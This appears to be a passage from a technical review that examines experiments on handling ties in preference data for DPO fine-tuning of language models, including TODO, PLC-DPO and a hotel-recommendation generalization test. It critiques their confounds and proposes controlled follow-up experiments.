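For the final version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added experiments on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solves 70.9% of the test problems, and sampled eight solutions to each training problem. If all eight were correct, they treated a random pair of them as a tie. They trained for one pass over the data and tried several values of β. They also ran another translation test, in which they counted a pair as a tie if different quality measures disagreed on which translation was better.

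Chen and colleagues report that their variants outperformed DPO on both tasks. They attribute the math improvement to the models more often staying correct on problems they could already solve.

The math ties are more convincing than those based on BLEURT, because two solutions with the correct final answer are equally good by the test's standard. But they also add new math problems to the training data. If a model always solves a problem correctly, its samples can't form a pair with one correct and one incorrect solution, so DPO on clear pairs would never train on that problem. Adding ties therefore changes both the loss and the choice of problems. To separate the two effects, researchers could add the same easy problems without tie labels, for example by ordinary training on one of the correct solutions.

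The translation ties are less clear, because when quality measures disagree about the winner, one translation may be more accurate and the other more fluent. Such a pair is more like a split vote than a pair everyone judges equal.

Neither experiment uses ties from human judges. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no substantial dataset with such ties existed, but the WebGPT comparisons and Chatbot Arena votes both include them.

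### TODO with different shares of ties

Guo and colleagues used human ties in one of their two datasets. But for their main experiments, they drew 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, where a tie means that GPT-4 gave both responses the same score. They built training sets with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties and kept the total fixed, so the set with the most ties had 14,000 decisive pairs instead of 20,000. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B for three passes with either DPO or its Rao-Kupper version, which they call TODO. The table shows the models' scores out of ten on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

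| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama with 30% ties, although the paper describes TODO as better throughout. If TODO won because it handles ties correctly, its lead should grow as ties become more common. But for Mistral, the lead shrank from 0.28 with no ties to 0.10 with 30% ties. For Llama, the lead grew until ties reached 20%, then vanished at 30%.

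The offset on decisive pairs is the only difference between the two methods when there are no ties, so it could explain much of TODO's lead. Mistral also got steadily worse as ties replaced decisive pairs, even with TODO. Llama did best with 20% ties, but it also did so with DPO, which treats those ties as wins. That sample of 20,000 pairs may have suited Llama better, or the peak may be due to chance. The paper doesn't report the variation between runs.

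Other benchmarks suggest that this variation can be large. On six multiple-choice tests, Mistral trained with DPO averaged 66.2% with no ties, 70.6% with 10%, 70.8% with 20% and 65.6% with 30%. There is no obvious reason why 10% ties would raise the average by over four points and 30% would erase the gain. Llama averaged 71.1% before any preference training and between 70.4% and 71.1% after it, whatever the method and share of ties.

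On RewardBench, TODO outscored DPO at every share of ties. With no ties, the lead was 2.6 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Llama. Over 90% of that lead came from one of the five categories, which consists of pairs from earlier preference datasets. In the category of difficult chat comparisons, TODO scored 2.2 and 1.5 points lower than DPO.

### A near-control for the offset

Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on 20,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with either no ties or 17% ties, the dataset's natural share. In these runs and another set on UltraFeedback, they tried several values of the threshold α and used GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell shows accuracy on 1,500 decisive test pairs, followed by the MT Bench score.

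| Training data | DPO | TODO, α = 0.1 | TODO, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4%, 5.94 | 77.2%, 5.85 | 77.3%, 5.73 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0%, 5.55 | 76.4%, 5.96 | 76.9%, 5.91 |
| Arena, no ties | 77.5%, 5.50 | 76.8%, 5.52 | 77.5%, 5.69 |
| Arena, 17% ties | 76.3%, 5.71 | 78.5%, 5.83 | 77.9%, 5.78 |

(When the paper compares TODO with other methods on these datasets, it lists the results for α = 0.1, although the main experiments used 0.5.)

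With α = 0.1, the offset is so small that the update weight on decisive pairs is at most 11% larger than DPO's, so without ties this version is nearly the same as DPO. The differences between them in the table's two rows without ties, up to 0.8 percentage points in accuracy and 0.09 on MT Bench, therefore give a rough idea of the variation between runs. With ties, it beat DPO by 1.4 and 2.1 points in accuracy, and by 0.41 and 0.12 on MT Bench.

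Better treatment of ties probably accounts for some of this lead, since the offset can explain very little of it. The evidence isn't strong, because accuracy on 1,500 pairs has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The comparison also shows only that a tie loss is better than assigning each tie an arbitrary winner. To find out whether ties are worth including at all, the researchers would have needed to train on the same 16,000 decisive UltraFeedback pairs with and without the 4,000 ties.

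The results also weaken the case for the offset. With α = 0.5 and no ties, TODO scored 0.28 higher than DPO on UltraFeedback when GPT-4 Turbo judged Mistral's answers, but 0.21 lower when GPT-4o judged them. On Arena data, it scored 0.19 higher. Offset DPO performed almost the same as DPO on UltraFeedback without ties, with an accuracy of 76.8% and an MT Bench score of 5.95.

The judge also affects whether ties seem to help. With 20% ties instead of none, TODO's score for Mistral fell from 6.74 to 6.41 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge but rose from 5.73 to 5.91 when GPT-4o was. Because the direction of the effect depends on the judge, these results are too uncertain to show what share of ties is best.

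A very large offset clearly hurt performance, even when training didn't diverge. On UltraFeedback with 20% ties, the MT Bench score was 5.41 for α = 1.2, compared with 5.91 for α = 0.5. Chen and colleagues used a similar threshold of 1.10 without reporting divergence, but their values of β were much larger.

### Correcting forced choices

Liu, Ge and Zhu tested language models on the opposite problem, where the data contain no ties because annotators had to choose. Their correction raised test accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% for a model with 160 million parameters. With a larger model, the correction had win rates of 54% to 56%.

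These gains don't show that the correction removes the bias from forced choices, because it works in the wrong direction, as explained earlier. With θ = 3, it multiplies small reward differences by about 4/3 before computing the loss. In DPO, this has the same effect as raising β by a third, which could explain the improvement. The small model was also barely above chance before the correction, so a different β might have helped it just as much. Testing both versions over a range of β values would show whether the correction does more than change β.

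Liu, Ge and Zhu also ran a test with the ties that language models had labeled in HH-RLHF. As described earlier, these ties are rare and often disputed. They can have only a small effect unless training oversamples them, and a poor result could be due to the labels as much as the loss function.

### Near-ties with random winners

Ordinary DPO can benefit from near-ties if their labels are random. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes an experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to recommend hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. In the training data, irrelevant details, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, correlated with that value at 0.99. The researchers tested the model on hotels where this correlation was the same, absent or reversed.

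| Training pairs | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The loss was ordinary DPO throughout. The ties were additional data, so more training could explain part of the improvement, but not the difference between 77% and 87%, because those two training sets were the same size. In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the number of decisive pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% by 32,000 training pairs.

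Ties helped most on questions unlike those in the training data, and the tests by Chen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues mostly didn't target such questions. If the experiment had tested only hotels with the usual correlation, the ties would have seemed useless. However, the hotel data are artificial, and few real preference datasets are likely to contain irrelevant features that correlate so strongly with quality.

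The post also argues against looking harder for the better response in a near-tie. Annotators are most likely to be swayed by irrelevant features when the difference is small, so the extra labels could strengthen the model's reliance on those features. The long translations that Chen and colleagues got from listed BLEURT winners fit this argument. Random labels or half-labels avoid the problem because they don't favor either response.

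In experiments that included language models, Moya and colleagues found that a smaller set of ties, chosen by their predicted effect or by their margin, reduced the reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random set. They made their ties by changing irrelevant features of a preferred response while trying to keep its quality the same. This easily produces ties with large irrelevant differences, but only for features that someone has thought to change.

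### Finding ties during training

Most preference datasets don't record which pairs were close. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) try to infer this from the language model's reward margins. For each pair, their method computes weights for three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie. It then mixes three losses according to these weights. Training starts with ordinary DPO because the margins are uninformative at first.

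Researchers trained several models on UltraFeedback Binarized and other datasets. Their method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Label smoothing, which treats ties recorded as wins the same as clear wins, lost to ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons for three models trained on UltraFeedback Binarized.

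But the method's success isn't good evidence about ties, because it identifies them by an average margin rather than a margin near zero. It subtracts a running average from each margin, divides by the standard deviation, and gives "tie" the most weight when the result is near zero. Suppose the average margin is 2, with a standard deviation of 2. A pair with a margin of zero then has a standardized margin of −1. If all three possibilities start with equal weight and the method's two temperature settings are 1, "reversed" gets 79% of the weight and "tie" only 11%. Much of the method's benefit may come from correcting wrong labels.

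It also uses an unusual loss for ties, which treats each tie as a full win for whichever response the model currently favors less. The gradient therefore has a weight of at least one half even when the margin is tiny, whereas the gradient from a label of one half shrinks to zero as the margin does.

When a prompt has several responses, researchers can also discard ties but keep the rest of the ranking. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) place responses with equal scores in the same layer of a graph and train only on comparisons between layers. They report better results on reasoning and programming tasks than with methods based on pairs or strict rankings. A tie adds nothing to their loss, but the remaining comparisons still push the rewards of tied responses toward the same value, as with OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT.

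### Separating the offset, the regularization and the ties

Across these experiments, recording an arbitrary or nearly arbitrary winner for a tie was usually a poor choice. It lowered the best score on all three tasks in Chen and colleagues' work and accuracy on both datasets in the second set of tests by Guo and colleagues. Half-labels and tie losses mostly avoided these drops. Random winners helped in the hotel experiment, which is compatible with these results because that experiment measured performance after the irrelevant correlations had changed.

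The two main studies also agree that ties restrain DPO. Chen and colleagues found smaller reward margins and generally lower KL divergence with ties. Guo and colleagues didn't report KL divergence, but their reward margins grew more slowly under both DPO and TODO when the training data contained more ties. These results don't show that the information in the ties caused the improvement, since a higher β also restrains the model.

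An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the decisive pairs fixed and changing one thing at a time. Researchers could train DPO and DPO-RK on the decisive pairs alone to measure the effect of the offset, then train DPO-RK again with ties from human annotators included to measure what ties add. Adding ties labeled one half to ordinary DPO would show whether a special tie loss is necessary.

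Researchers need a placebo to tell whether ties help by regularizing the model or by adding information. They could take random pairs of responses that nobody has compared, label them as ties, and add as many of them to the decisive pairs as there were real ties. These false ties would also pull the model toward the reference odds, but they would contain no judgment that the responses are equally good. If they helped as much as real ties at the same KL divergence, the benefit would come from regularization. If real ties helped more, the annotators' judgments would be adding information that a higher β can't provide.

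Each version would need to be trained with several random seeds and enough values of β that the versions' ranges of KL divergence overlap. The tests should also include pairs that annotators call equal and questions unlike those in the training data. Otherwise, the tests could miss the benefits that ties seem most likely to provide.
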